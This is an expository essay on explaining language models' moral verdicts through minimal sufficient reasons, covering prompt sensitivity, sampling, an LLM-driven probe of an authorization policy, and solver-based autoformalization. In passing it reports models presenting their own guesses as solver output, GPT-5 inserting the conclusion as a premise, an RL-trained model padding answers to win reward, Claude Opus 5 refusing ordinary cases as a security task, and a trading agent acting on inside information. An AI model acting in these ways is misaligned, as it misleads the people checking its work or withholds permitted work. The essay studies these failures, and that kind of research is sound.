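Most language models have a temperature setting that controls how random their outputs are. Lowering it makes verdicts more consistent, but it can also change which verdict is most common. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put models in the position of a trading agent with inside information and repeated the same scenario 300 times at each setting. DeepSeek V3.1 traded illegally in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6. A majority vote would record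 "doesn't trade" at 0 and "trades" at 0.6, so a table of verdicts describes the model only at the temperature used to build it. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused to trade at every setting, so their verdicts on this case would be easy to record.

A majority vote also hides influences that don't change the verdict. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models moral dilemmas and then changed one aspect of the context, for instance by making the hostages in a kidnapping the reader's own family. Most of these changes made a model 5 to 15 percentage points more likely, on average, to break the moral rule at stake. If a change raises that likelihood from 20% to 30%, the majority verdict stays the same, and the changed fact may appear in no sufficient reason even though it affected the answers.

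### When the wording matters

Rewording a case can change a model's verdict more than changing the facts does. In their main experiment, Libert and colleagues gave nine models three workplace dilemmas, such as whether an AI agent should stop a chemical leak without waiting for lawyers' approval. They wrote five versions of each dilemma with the same morally relevant facts and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of stakes. For eight of the nine models, at least one dilemma had two versions that, at the same level of stakes, differed by more than 50 percentage points in how often the model chose an action. The largest gap was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

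With gaps that large, a table built from one version might give reasons that don't hold for any other. But the problem depends on both the model and the dilemma. On a measure that combines stability under rewording with three other kinds of consistency, Llama 3.3 got a perfect score for the chemical leak but only 0.36 for a dilemma about what to tell a bank's customer. It makes sense to test a few rewordings before building a complete table.

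The form of the question also affects the answer. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, posed 20 dilemmas to ten models in many equivalent forms, for a total of 1.35 million trials. A consistent model that says "yes" when asked whether it approves of an act should say "no" when asked whether it opposes it. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a strong bias toward the word "no" in both cases, and a weaker one toward whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had no clear bias toward either word, but when the options were labelled A and B, it tended to affirm whichever attitude the question mentioned, approval or opposition.

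A table built from the question "Is this wrong?" could therefore yield different reasons than one built from "Is this acceptable?". Huang's most promising remedy is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model classify the answer. Two classifiers from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored, and the results correlated well with the models' ratings of the same acts on a numerical scale.

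The table can account for differences in wording in two ways. We can require a reason to hold in every version of the text, which gives a stronger guarantee but longer reasons. Or we can pool the answers from all versions and take the majority, but then a reason that holds for the pooled verdict may fail for a particular phrasing. Sauter and Schirmer pooled their answers. They asked each question in three forms, with the options in both orders, and repeated each version ten times. Doing the same for all 256 combinations of eight features would take 15,360 questions.

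### Facts that can't vary freely, and facts left out

Some combinations of features make no sense. An injury can't be severe if nobody was hurt, and an agent can't break a promise that nobody made. Sauter and Schirmer ran into this problem with only three kinds of change. They left out changes that didn't fit a dilemma, such as making the victim a relative when the story has only one person. Only 108 of their 302 dilemmas could take all three changes.

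We can delete the impossible rows, much as Gorji and Rubin exclude impossible cases. If we kept them, the model might respond to the contradiction instead of the moral facts. Unusual but possible combinations are harder to handle. A lie that saves a life is rare, but it should stay in the table because it could show that a lie isn't a sufficient reason.

The larger limitation is that the list is incomplete. If {lie} is sufficient in Anna's table, the model condemns Anna whenever she lies to this brother about this loan. We don't know whether it would still condemn her if the brother were a gambler, because no row mentions gambling. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) points out that a real situation can be described in infinitely many ways, and that whoever writes a moral vignette has already picked out the details that matter. The author of a table does the same, so the table can't show that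 the model relies on a detail the author never thought of.

Even irrelevant text can affect a model's moral choices. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) measures how much adding an unrelated passage to the prompt changed models' choices in fairly clear-cut dilemmas. For Gemma 3 27B, an emotionally negative passage shifted the probability of the moral choice by 11.4 percentage points on average, compared with about 1 point for a neutral passage. For Qwen3 32B, negative passages shifted it by only 1.5 points. Testing each case with several different passages would show only whether a reason still holds with those passages.

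### Sampling instead of asking everything

When the list is too long for a complete table, we can hold the proposed reason fixed and fill in the other features at random. If 300 random completions all get the same verdict, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of completions would get a different one. The calculation is short. If 1% did get a different verdict, the chance of missing them all would be

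0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5%. More generally, n agreeing samples put the failure rate below about 3/n. The number of features doesn't matter, so a list of 20 needs no more samples than a list of ten. Each sample can also use a random wording and a fresh answer from the model, so that one test covers all three sources of variation.

This gives a probabilistic sufficient reason, which may still fail in 1% of completions. With 20 yes-or-no features and two of them fixed, that is more than 2,600 counterexamples. They could include every case in which a lie saves a life, if the sampling seldom produces such cases. It therefore helps to also test completions chosen to break the reason.

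Searching for a reason also raises the chance of accepting an inadequate one, because we test many candidates. Suppose we test 20 sets of facts, each with a true failure rate of 1%. Each has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. We can correct for this by testing the set we finally choose on 300 samples that were not used in the search.

Researchers already collect large samples of moral verdicts, but they usually don't summarise them as sufficient reasons. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 10,000 self-driving-car dilemmas that vary nine factors, such as age, species and the number of people at risk, and reports how much each factor changes the model's choices on average. An average effect doesn't identify which facts were enough for the verdict in a particular case. In the four-feature model of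 wrongdoing, for example, adding rudeness raises the share of acts judged wrong by only 12.5 percentage points, even though harm and rudeness together guarantee that verdict.

Another way to ask fewer questions is to fit a simple model to the answers and explain the simple model instead. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each described by four attributes. A weighted sum of the differences between the two options predicted 80.4% of the language models' choices on new problems. Exact reasons are easy to find for a weighted sum, but they would explain the simple model, which gets about one choice in five wrong. They are better used as suggestions to test on the language model itself.

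### MiSS: suggest, then test

In *MiSS*, Xing and Lagniez (2026) turn this idea into a complete search method. They use it to explain classifiers that recognise objects from 3D point clouds, which are sets of points on an object's surface. The method uses only the classifier's outputs. It divides the object into 16 or 40 regions and searches for the smallest group that preserves the label at least 85% of the time when the other regions are replaced with random pieces of other objects.

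To test a group, the program creates altered objects in batches of 100 and calculates upper and lower bounds on how often the label stays the same. It accepts the group once the lower bound is above 85% and rejects it once the upper bound is below 85%. If neither has happened after 500 altered objects, it uses the raw percentage and accepts the group if the label stayed the same for at least 425 of them.

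The search starts by testing every region alone. The program uses the results to estimate how much each region helps to preserve the label, and a solver uses these estimates to propose small, promising groups. The program looks only for smaller groups after one passes, and rules out all subsets of any group that fails. If the solver runs out of candidates, the program reports the smallest group that passed.

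This works on models that no verifier can handle, but it gives up several guarantees:

- The label has to survive in 85% of the altered cases, not all of them.
- Each test can be wrong, and the proof that the final group is the smallest assumes that none of them was.
- The proof also assumes that adding a region to a sufficient group never makes it insufficient, which can fail for probabilistic reasons.
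- The search normally stops after 60 seconds, and if candidates remain, a smaller group may exist.

Xing and Lagniez themselves warn against treating the results as a safety certificate. On ModelNet40, a collection of objects in 40 categories, the groups preserved the label in 87% of tests for one classifier and 90% for another, compared with 59% and 83% for Anchor. Anchor has a slightly different goal, which *MAnchors* (2025) defines as finding the rule that covers the most cases among those that reach a chosen precision with a stated confidence. On ten ordinary datasets, the average for MiSS ranged from 77% to nearly 100% and was below 85% on four of them.

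Nobody seems to have tried MiSS on language models. Facts about a case could replace regions, but the method would be of little use with a short list of facts. With eight facts, testing each one alone could take up to 4,000 questions, while filling in the complete table with ten repeats of each case takes 2,560. Sampling becomes worthwhile with longer lists.

For stories, it would matter a great deal whether a test replaces facts or only deletes them. Xing and Lagniez replace regions of an image because an object with holes in it no longer looks like anything the classifier was trained on. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) uses a test for image classifiers that takes less computation. It sets all the internal signals outside a group to zero and checks once whether the label stays the same. One such test is enough for the weighted sum of wrongdoing, where absence is always the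 worst case. But a language model might condemn "she cut him with a knife" on its own and permit it once the story adds that she was his surgeon and he had consented. A test that only deletes facts would never find that counterexample.

### Can a language model do the questioning?

A language model can also be used to investigate another system's decisions and try to explain them. Arunkumar and colleagues tested this on GlassGate, a policy that decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action such as sending an email or transferring money. GlassGate's decisions are about authorization, not morality.

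Each request to GlassGate has ten features, including the tool the agent wants to use, the destination, the user's role and whether the data contains credentials such as passwords. There are 124,416 possible requests. The policy blocks any request that matches one of eight rules and allows the rest. One rule blocks requests that would send credentials to a public or unknown site by email, web upload or file. The minimal sufficient reason for such a block might be {tool, destination, credentials}.

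The investigator sees one request and the decision on it, but never sees the rules. It has 30 turns and two tools. One returns the policy's decision on any altered request. The other reports whether a proposed set of features is sufficient, and is always right because a computer can run the policy on every possible request. This also lets the researchers' program list every minimal sufficient reason for the decision, and an answer counts as exact only if it is on that list.

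The deletion algorithm solves every case by using the sufficiency tool ten times, once for each feature. A simpler strategy, which changes one feature at a time and reports those that flip the decision, was right in 52% of cases. It finds only the features that all the minimal sufficient reasons share, so it fails when a request has more than one minimal sufficient reason, as over half of all possible requests do.

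With the tools and no further advice, Claude Haiku 4.5 found an exact reason in 58% of 120 cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in 16%. Both often included a feature too many. Adding one sentence that told them to remove any unnecessary feature from the reason raised these figures to 75% and 43%.

Claude Sonnet 5 got only 50%, or 51% with the extra sentence, mostly because of formatting. In 55 of the 120 cases it twice replied in prose instead of the required format, which ended the attempt with a score of zero. With the extra sentence, 94% of the answers it did submit were exact, but those cases were easier than average, and Haiku got 95% on the same ones. Claude Opus 5 was right in all 21 cases it attempted, which were also easier than average, but it refused the rest, treating them as a security task.

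### Sufficient but no longer minimal

Arunkumar and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, to do the questioning. They trained one version on 2,000 worked examples of the deletion algorithm and another on 148 successful investigations by Opus and Sonnet. They then tested both on GlassGate and on three public policies that neither had seen, with three, seven and ten features. Every model was told to remove unnecessary features. Each cell gives the share of exact answers, followed by the share of sufficient ones.

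| Investigator | GlassGate | New policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0% / 25% | 8% / 85% |
| Qwen3-4B, taught by larger models | 53% / 78% | 50% / 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, taught by the algorithm | 92% / 98% | 48% / 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% / 91% | 100% / 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56% / 58% | 69% / 71% |

On GlassGate, the small model taught by the algorithm did better than Haiku, although with only 64 cases the difference could be due to chance. On the new policies, the small model's answers were still nearly always sufficient, but fewer than half were minimal. It had learned a routine of about ten checks and followed it even when the policy had only three features. Haiku was exact in all 47 cases it attempted on the new policies, probably because most of them have fewer features than GlassGate.

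The type of teacher mattered as well as the number of examples. With 148 examples each, the versions taught by the algorithm scored 69% to 97% on GlassGate over three training runs, while those taught by larger models scored 36% to 53%. On the new policies, the versions taught by larger models scored higher in every run. Training on the public policies instead gave 92% exact answers on those policies and 28% on GlassGate.

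The researchers then used reinforcement learning on the version taught by larger models, rewarding it for exact answers. Their first reward gave too much weight to sufficiency, so the model learned to add extra features to its answers. With a corrected reward, accuracy did not clearly change (56%, up from 53%), but the model stopped trying altered requests and spent all 30 turns on sufficiency checks. In a second run with the corrected reward, accuracy fell to 6%. So perfect feedback on every answer was not enough to teach the model to search well.

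### What carries over to moral verdicts

The most useful part of this experiment was a tool that always correctly reports whether a set is sufficient, and a moral judge that is itself a language model has no such tool. A program could provide one from a complete table, but it could then also run the deletion algorithm, so no language model would be needed to investigate. With sampling, each check would take about 300 questions, so ten checks would take about 3,000 and could still be wrong. GlassGate also differs from a language model judge because it gives the same decision every time and has no wording to vary.

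The finding about padding is more likely to carry over, because testing only for sufficiency doesn't reveal whether an investigator has listed unnecessary facts. An investigator's good record on one moral judge would also be weak evidence of how well it would do on another. Language models may be most useful before the table exists, for suggesting facts that its author hadn't thought to include.

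Researchers can test whether any of these methods works on a language model only if they already know the model's true reasons. *Pando* (2026) describes models trained to follow a known decision tree over ten named fields, with each decision depending on one to four of them. The paper uses these models to test other interpretability methods, but researchers could also question them about altered cases and compare the reasons they find with the tree's minimal sufficient reasons, which a program can compute exactly.

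## Does handing the verdict to a logic solver make a language model explainable?

Another way to get exact reasons is to have a language model read the story and a solver decide the verdict. Solvers need input in a precise logical form, so the model must first translate the text. This step is called autoformalization, and *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) surveys it. The solver then applies explicit rules to the translated facts, much as HERA applies an ethical principle to its model of a situation.

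Suppose we attach a language model to the four-feature model of wrongdoing and give it a story in which Ben loses his sister's passport and tells her he has posted it to her, and she misses her flight. The language model lists harm and deception as present, and a broken promise and rudeness as absent. The score is 3 + 2 = 5, so the verdict is "wrong". A program can instantly prove that the only minimal sufficient reason for this verdict is {harm, deception}.

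But the proof starts from the facts that the language model extracted from the story, so it doesn't explain why the model attributed the missed flight to Ben, or why it recorded no broken promise when Ben was presumably supposed to look after the passport. If t is the translation from story to facts and v is the set of rules that the solver applies, the verdict is v(t(story)). The minimal sufficient reason explains v but not t, which a language model still carries out.

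### Logic-Explainer and the crushed frog

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*, built a system of this kind called Logic-Explainer. Its input is a sentence about an act that people have already judged unacceptable. It has to work out which of six moral norms the act violates: care, fairness, authority, sanctity, loyalty or liberty. For the sentence "I crushed the frog", it works as follows:

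1. A parser identifies who did what to whom. The agent is "I", the action is "crushed" and the patient is "the frog".
2. GPT-3.5 writes an explanation and guesses the norm. Crushing is compression, compression is a pushing force and frogs are animals, so the act violates care.
3. GPT-3.5 translates the explanation into Prolog, a programming language based on if-then rules.
4. A solver combines these rules with others that the researchers supplied, one of which is that physically harming an animal violates care. It works backwards from each possible violation, looking for a chain of rules that connects it to the act.
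5. If the solver's conclusion matches GPT-3.5's guess, the explanation counts as valid. If it doesn't, the program keeps only the facts that the solver used, asks GPT-3.5 for missing facts and a new guess, and tries again.

GPT-3.5's explanation never mentions physical harm. The solver links the explanation's terms to physical harm by measuring how similar they are in meaning, and it can treat two terms as equivalent if they score at least 0.5. "Physical harm" scores 0.672 with "crush", 0.776 with "compression" and 0.823 with "pushing force". The solver uses the best match, so its proof goes from crushing to compression, then to a pushing force and finally to physical harm.

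This kind of matching can let the solver prove false conclusions. Pushing a stranded dog out of a river also involves a pushing force and an animal, so the same rules would count it as a violation of care. {Pushing force, animal} would be the system's actual reason for that verdict, and anyone who read it would see that something had gone wrong.

### What the validity figures measure

Quan and colleagues tested Logic-Explainer on 166 easy and 145 hard sentences from the ETHICS collection. They called a valid explanation redundant if it included a fact that the solver's proof didn't use. The table compares Logic-Explainer with chain-of-thought prompting, in which GPT-3.5 reasons step by step.

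| | Chain of thought | Logic-Explainer before refinement | Logic-Explainer after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, easy set | 22.9% | 40.4% | 65.1% |
| Redundant share of valid, easy set | 65.8% | 86.6% | 4.6% |
| Valid, hard set | 10.3% | 31.7% | 55.2% |
| Redundant share of valid, hard set | 66.7% | 78.3% | 6.2% |

The paper's summary reports that validity on the easy set rose from 22.9% to 65.1% and redundancy fell from 86.6% to 4.6%, but these comparisons use different baselines. The 22.9% is for chain of thought, while the 86.6% is for Logic-Explainer before refinement, which already had a validity of 40.4%. Combining the two measures gives a fairer comparison. After refinement, about 62% of the easy sentences had an explanation that was valid and not redundant, compared with 8% for chain of thought and 5% before refinement.

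GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so the numbers are now mostly of historical interest. The definition of "valid" still matters, because it requires only that the solver's answer match the language model's own guess, and both can be wrong. Logic-Explainer scored 57.6 out of 100 on the easy set for identifying the norm that human annotators had chosen, compared with 54.5 for chain of thought and 85.1 for people.

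### Why using every fact is not enough

The explanation for the frog counts as non-redundant because all three of its facts appear in the solver's proof. But "crush" and "physical harm" are similar enough to match directly, so the solver can still conclude that the act violates care if we delete the facts about compression and pushing. That leaves only the fact that frogs are animals, which would also be unnecessary if "frog" and "animal" were similar enough to match.

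Logic-Explainer checks whether the best proof uses each fact. For the explanation to be minimal, there must also be no other proof that works without that fact. The deletion algorithm could test this by running the solver again. Quan and colleagues report that the solver takes less than 0.1 seconds for an explanation with seven sentences, so the extra checks would take very little time.

Another example is "I left from the prison without checking out". After one round of refinement, the explanation has seven premises. The final version has three: leaving without permission breaks prison rules, disobeys the people who run the prison, and challenges the legitimacy of the justice system. The supplied rules treat disobeying a symbol of authority as a violation, so the premise about disobedience may well be enough on its own.

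Deletion would not make the proof a sufficient reason, because a sufficient reason has to hold for altered cases and GPT-3.5 writes new rules for every sentence. If the sentence were "I crushed the frog because it was dying in agony", GPT-3.5 might write different rules and the verdict might change. A proof based on the original rules cannot show whether it would. A reason can cover altered cases only if the rules are fixed in advance, as they are in HERA.

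The choice of logic also affects which reasons appear. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, tested a related system on 103 reasoning problems, many of them from bioethics. GPT-4o did best with a logic in which obligations imply permissions, producing an explanation that passed the prover's check for 77.67% of the problems. In one problem, a patient who is severely confused by a fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. When the first proof failed in this logic, GPT-4o proposed the premise that if the benefit is the main consideration and the reason against treatment no longer applies, you ought to treat. In ordinary first-order logic, it instead proposed an exception to respecting refusals for patients who aren't competent. The first premise nearly states the verdict, so a proof that relies on it would explain very little.

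### Reddit comments as evidence

Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Are You the A-hole?*, used fixed rules to judge posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-5.1 read the comments on each post and recorded whether each one attributed four things to the person who wrote the post: harm, intent, empathy and an apology. It also rated the quality of each comment's reasoning on five scales from 1 to 5. These ratings gave the comment two weights:

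- for harm and intent, (justification + deliberation) × freedom from bias
- for empathy and apology, (ethical principle + fairness) × freedom from bias

Each weight is between 2 and 50. Microsoft's Z3 solver then found the combination of the four facts whose conflicts with the comments had the lowest total weight.

Nothing links the four facts at this stage, so the solver just tallies a weighted vote on each one. One comment with a weight of 50 outweighs nine opposing comments with a weight of 5 each. Munir and colleagues give an example with ten such opposing comments and say the single comment would win, but that would be a tie, 50 to 50. GPT-5.1 also had to record yes or no for every fact, so a comment that never mentioned an apology presumably counted as a vote that there wasn't one.

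A short set of rules turns the four facts into a verdict. Munir and colleagues don't compute minimal sufficient reasons, but we can read them off the rules:

| Verdict | When the rules give it | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The poster is not at fault | There was no harm | {no harm} |
| The poster is at fault | The harm was intentional | {harm, intent} |
| Nobody is at fault | The harm was accidental, and the poster showed empathy or apologised | {harm, no intent, empathy} or {harm, no intent, apology} |
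| Everyone is at fault | The harm was accidental, and the poster did neither | {harm, no intent, no empathy, no apology} |

If a poster who caused accidental harm showed empathy and apologised, both reasons in the third row apply. The last row shows that the rules can produce a verdict that everyone is at fault without any information about how anyone except the poster behaved. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

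In one case, the poster had called someone a "creep" and slammed a door. Reddit judged the poster not at fault, but the combined system reached a different verdict. Munir and colleagues, who designed the system, attribute the change to avoidable harm with too little empathy and repair. But their rules don't allow that verdict for accidental harm, so the system must have found that the harm was intentional. Their explanation doesn't mention intent, and under their rules empathy and apologies make no difference when harm is intentional. The minimal sufficient reason would have been more accurate than their explanation.

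### Whose reasons are they?

Munir and colleagues ran the system on 600 posts that had divided commenters, and it changed Reddit's verdict on 372 (62%). Reddit's verdict is the label on the highest-scoring comment, though they call it the majority verdict. Most changes were from "not at fault" to "at fault". Three reviewers who judged 50 posts without seeing Reddit's verdict agreed with the system 86% of the time. This suggests its verdicts are reasonable, but Munir and colleagues don't report how often the reviewers agreed with Reddit on the same posts.

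The reason {harm, intent} explains why the combined system found a poster at fault. It doesn't explain Reddit's verdict, even when the two verdicts match, because the people who voted for the top comment may have had other reasons. It also doesn't explain what GPT-5.1 would have decided, since the study used GPT-5.1 only to read and rate comments. If GPT-5.1 had judged the posts itself, it might have considered provocation or consent, which the rules leave out.

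If the combined system's verdict takes effect, its reasons are the right ones to give. But suppose a company lets a chatbot decide and uses a solver only to produce explanations. The solver's reasons would then be rationales for the chatbot's decision, however rigorous the proofs.

We should also check that the solver really produced the verdict, because a language model can present its own guess as a solver's output. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, asked five models to translate legal clauses into logic and report what a solver would conclude. When the researchers ran the solver themselves, every model had sometimes reported a conclusion that the solver didn't reach. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% if we leave out translations that wouldn't run.

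### How often is the translation wrong?

In the Reddit study, people checked GPT-5.1's readings of 400 comments and judged 81% of the readings correct. In 7%, the main problem was that GPT-5.1 had misattributed something to the poster. More evidence comes from law, where rules also have exceptions and rely on unwritten assumptions.

Wang and colleagues used clauses from real confidentiality agreements and asked whether a given statement followed from a clause, contradicted it or did neither. When the models translated the text and a solver gave the answer, accuracy ranged from 42.1% for Llama 3.1 8B to 74.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 48%. Some translations were code that wouldn't run, and others contained rules that weren't in the text. For instance, the translation of a clause about returning materials on request added rules about what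 the parties could keep and which duties would outlast the agreement.

In *DEONTICBENCH*, Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) had models translate both the law and the facts of a case into Prolog. The best result on a set of tax calculations was 44.4%, but this is not a typical success rate because the cases were chosen for their difficulty. The researchers also examined the hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt. For tax calculations without worked examples, 52% of the errors came from misstated facts and 35% from applying the wrong rule. For housing law, more than 90% came from applying the wrong rule. A system with fixed rules, like the one for Reddit posts, would avoid many of the errors about rules but could still get the facts wrong. Many of the faulty programs also ran without any problem, so successful execution doesn't show that a translation is right.

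A translation can even contain the conclusion it is supposed to support. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. In one experiment, each model translated the problem first and then had to prove the answer without changing the translation. Over three runs, the researchers analysed 105 cases in which GPT-5 broke this rule by adding a premise, and in 59 of them the premise was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 rarely did this, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise so that the proof became trivial. For example, it translated the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo as winning the most medals at the last Olympics, which was what it had to prove. A similar mistake in a moral case would be to translate "she hurt him" as "she wronged him".

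Such tricks were rare when the models wrote the translation and the proof together. In that setting, 77% of the 124 wrong answers came from faithful translations. Newer models also seem to translate better. In mathematics, *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports that 87.2% of one system's translations passed a computer's check of their form, but only 57.7% also kept the original meaning. An AI grader rejected 54 translations by two newer models in the same study, but a closer review found real translation errors in only 4 of them.

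### Can people check the facts?

Someone who knows the story can read the extracted facts, correct any mistakes and run the solver again, which isn't possible with the numbers inside a neural network. Minimal sufficient reasons make this easier by identifying which facts need checking. If the Reddit system finds a poster at fault, a reviewer has to check only the harm and the intent, because a mistake about the apology can't change the verdict.

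Wang and colleagues suggest something similar for lawyers. A solver would find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its answer, and the lawyer would decide whether to accept them. Such a set is close to a contrastive reason, and the lawyer wouldn't have to spell out every background assumption in advance.

But errors can be hard to spot even for people who are looking for them. One of the sample translations in *Logic-Explainer*'s instructions to GPT-3.5 is backwards, turning "crush is compression" into a rule that all compression is crushing. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes three incorrect translations by a model from January 2024 that the researchers had accepted as correct. They noticed the errors only while writing the paper.

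Automatic checks help, but they also miss errors. *FOL-Proof* (2026) tested language models as checkers of logical translations. On the hardest of four benchmarks, the best model scored 63.9%, where guessing would score 50%. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) translated Texas traffic and wildlife laws into logic, back into English and into logic again, then used a solver to check whether the two logical versions were equivalent. Between 45% and 67% of the laws passed at first, and 79% to 95% passed after the models repaired the step that seemed to be at fault. About 16% of those that passed still seemed to have changed in meaning, according to a rough automatic comparison of the English versions. The method can't detect a condition that is missing from both logical versions.

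The hardest mistakes to catch may be in the choice of concepts. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had AI agents translate European data-protection law into formal logic and asked people to review the results. The agents did well when a rule had clear conditions, but struggled with absolute rights, narrow exceptions and violations that consist of failing to act. Nguyen and colleagues trace these failures mainly to how the agents chose to represent the law, and found that a translation could be logically consistent but legally wrong.

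With moral verdicts, a reviewer may also have nothing to correct because the relevant fact isn't on the list. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that their four facts leave out consent, unequal power and the history between the people involved. Some of the listed facts are also moral judgments themselves. If two reviewers disagree about whether calling someone a "creep" was intentional harm, they disagree about most of what the verdict depends on, and the solver's part is easy once they have settled that.

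Correcting a fact fixes one verdict, but it doesn't explain why the language model got the fact wrong. To find out, we could treat "the poster intended the harm" as another verdict and run the model on altered versions of the story. Suppose it labels the harm intended when the poster is a man but not when the poster is a woman who did the same thing. {Harm, intent} would still be a correct reason for the solver's verdict on the man, but any sufficient reason in terms of the story itself would have to include his gender.

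## Does a minimal sufficient reason show what matters morally?

Even if a language model extracts every fact of a story correctly and a solver proves which facts fixed the verdict, those facts may not be the ones that matter morally. The verdict may be wrong, or it may be correct but have a minimal sufficient reason that no thoughtful person would give. To isolate the second problem, suppose for now that the four-feature model classifies an act as wrong exactly when it is wrong. The model scores harm 3, deception and a broken promise 2 each, and rudeness 1, and it classifies an act as wrong if the total is 4 or more.

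### Choosing among several reasons

If an act has all four features, {harm, rudeness} is one of four minimal sufficient reasons for condemning it. This would be a strange explanation to give the victim of the deception, because it includes rudeness but omits deception, which counts for twice as much.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) describes sorting the most relevant considerations from the rest as a central task of moral reasoning. For example, a surrogate motherhood contract is like an agreement with a babysitter, because it pays for child care, but also like one with a prostitute, because it pays for the intimate use of someone's body. Both descriptions are true, so people can agree on every fact and still disagree about which one matters more. Minimality doesn't settle this disagreement, because a reason can contain nothing unnecessary and still leave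 out what is most important.

A system could avoid choosing among minimal sufficient reasons by reporting all of them. That works well with four short reasons, but some verdicts have thousands. Another option is to report only the facts that all the reasons share. If the agent had kept the promise, this would rightly emphasize harm, which would belong to both of the remaining reasons. But the worst act has all four features, and its reasons have no fact in common, so the system would give no explanation for it. Similarly, HERA finds no INUS reason when pulling the lever kills two people.

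The complete reason, which combines all the minimal ones in a single formula, does better. Here the formula means that the act did harm and had at least one other fault, and that the deception and the broken promise would have been enough even without the harm. Nobody has to choose what to leave out, and a listener can tell that the rudeness could have made a difference only together with the harm. For a model with few features, this is the best of the three answers. It is less useful for a model like the one that predicted politicians' parties from their votes, where a single reason contained at least nine votes.

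### What favours an act and what lets it count

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that facts can bear on what we ought to do in different ways. Vorobej (2012), in *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance*, sets out one of his main examples, which has four premises:

- I promised to do it.
- Nobody forced me to promise.
- I am able to do it.
- There is no greater reason not to do it.

Suppose I promised to do something, I wasn't forced to promise, I am able to do it, and there is no greater reason against it. I therefore ought to do it. For Dancy, only the promise favours the act. Being able to do something is no reason to do it, but I would have no reason to keep the promise if I couldn't. He calls such a condition an enabler, and the absence of force is another. The absence of a greater reason against the act is also an enabler, but it works a little differently. If there were a greater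 reason against the act, the promise would still favour it but would no longer settle what I ought to do.

Suppose a model returns "ought" exactly when all four premises are true. That verdict then has only one minimal sufficient reason, which lists all four premises without distinguishing them. Contrastive reasons don't distinguish them either, because making any one premise false flips the verdict. No method that uses only the model's verdicts could tell the promise from the enablers, because swapping the labels "promised" and "able" in a table of all sixteen cases would leave every verdict the same.

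The problem is more obvious when a reason consists entirely of absences. In the model of wrongdoing, for example, the reason for permitting a rude lie is {no harm, no broken promise}. But the fact that a lie harmed nobody hardly counts in favour of telling it.

Strandberg gives the best reply in *Particularism and Supervenience*. On this view, what makes an act wrong is a set of non-moral properties that guarantees wrongness in anything that has them all, and that includes no superfluous properties. This is nearly the definition of a minimal sufficient reason, applied to wrongness itself instead of a model's verdict. The main difference is that Strandberg's guarantee must hold necessarily, not just across a chosen range of alternatives.

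A minimal sufficient reason will often include enablers. Strandberg argues that an enabler can belong to a set that makes an act obligatory even if it can't make the act obligatory by itself. The ability to keep a promise is as responsible for the obligation as the promise is, since the obligation wouldn't exist if either were missing. We also naturally explain why someone ought to help by saying that she promised to and is able to.

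Strandberg argues that the promise seems special because we mention what our listeners don't already take for granted. We normally assume that people make promises freely, so we mention the promise and leave out the absence of force. In a society where people routinely extracted promises by threats, people might well mention the freedom as well as the promise. This also explains why so many enablers are absences, because we tend to assume that a thing lacks a property until someone tells us otherwise.

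Dancy argues against building enablers into reasons. People who realise they were tricked into a promise often feel some compunction about breaking it. If the reason to act had been "I freely promised", nothing would be left of it then, and the feeling would be hard to explain. Strandberg points out that Dancy's own view has the same difficulty, because on that view a promise without its enabler is no reason at all. This answers Dancy's argument but doesn't prove that enablers are parts of reasons.

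Strandberg also suggests, as a compromise, that enablers may be part of what makes an act obligatory without being among the agent's reasons for doing it, which are the considerations people normally have in mind when they decide. On that view, a minimal sufficient reason could explain well why an act is obligatory and still be a poor guide to how someone should decide whether to do it.

Vorobej proposes that an enabler is often a fact that is irrelevant by itself but strengthens the support that another fact gives. A program can't easily use this test to pick out the enablers in the promise model. If all sixteen cases are equally likely, learning that any one of the four facts holds doubles the probability of "ought" from 1/16 to 1/8, so none of them looks irrelevant by itself. A developer could instead label the features in advance. The software could then explain that you ought to do it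 because you promised, given that you are able to and nobody forced you. This would be a better explanation, but the labels would be the developer's own moral judgments, and the proof would not support them.

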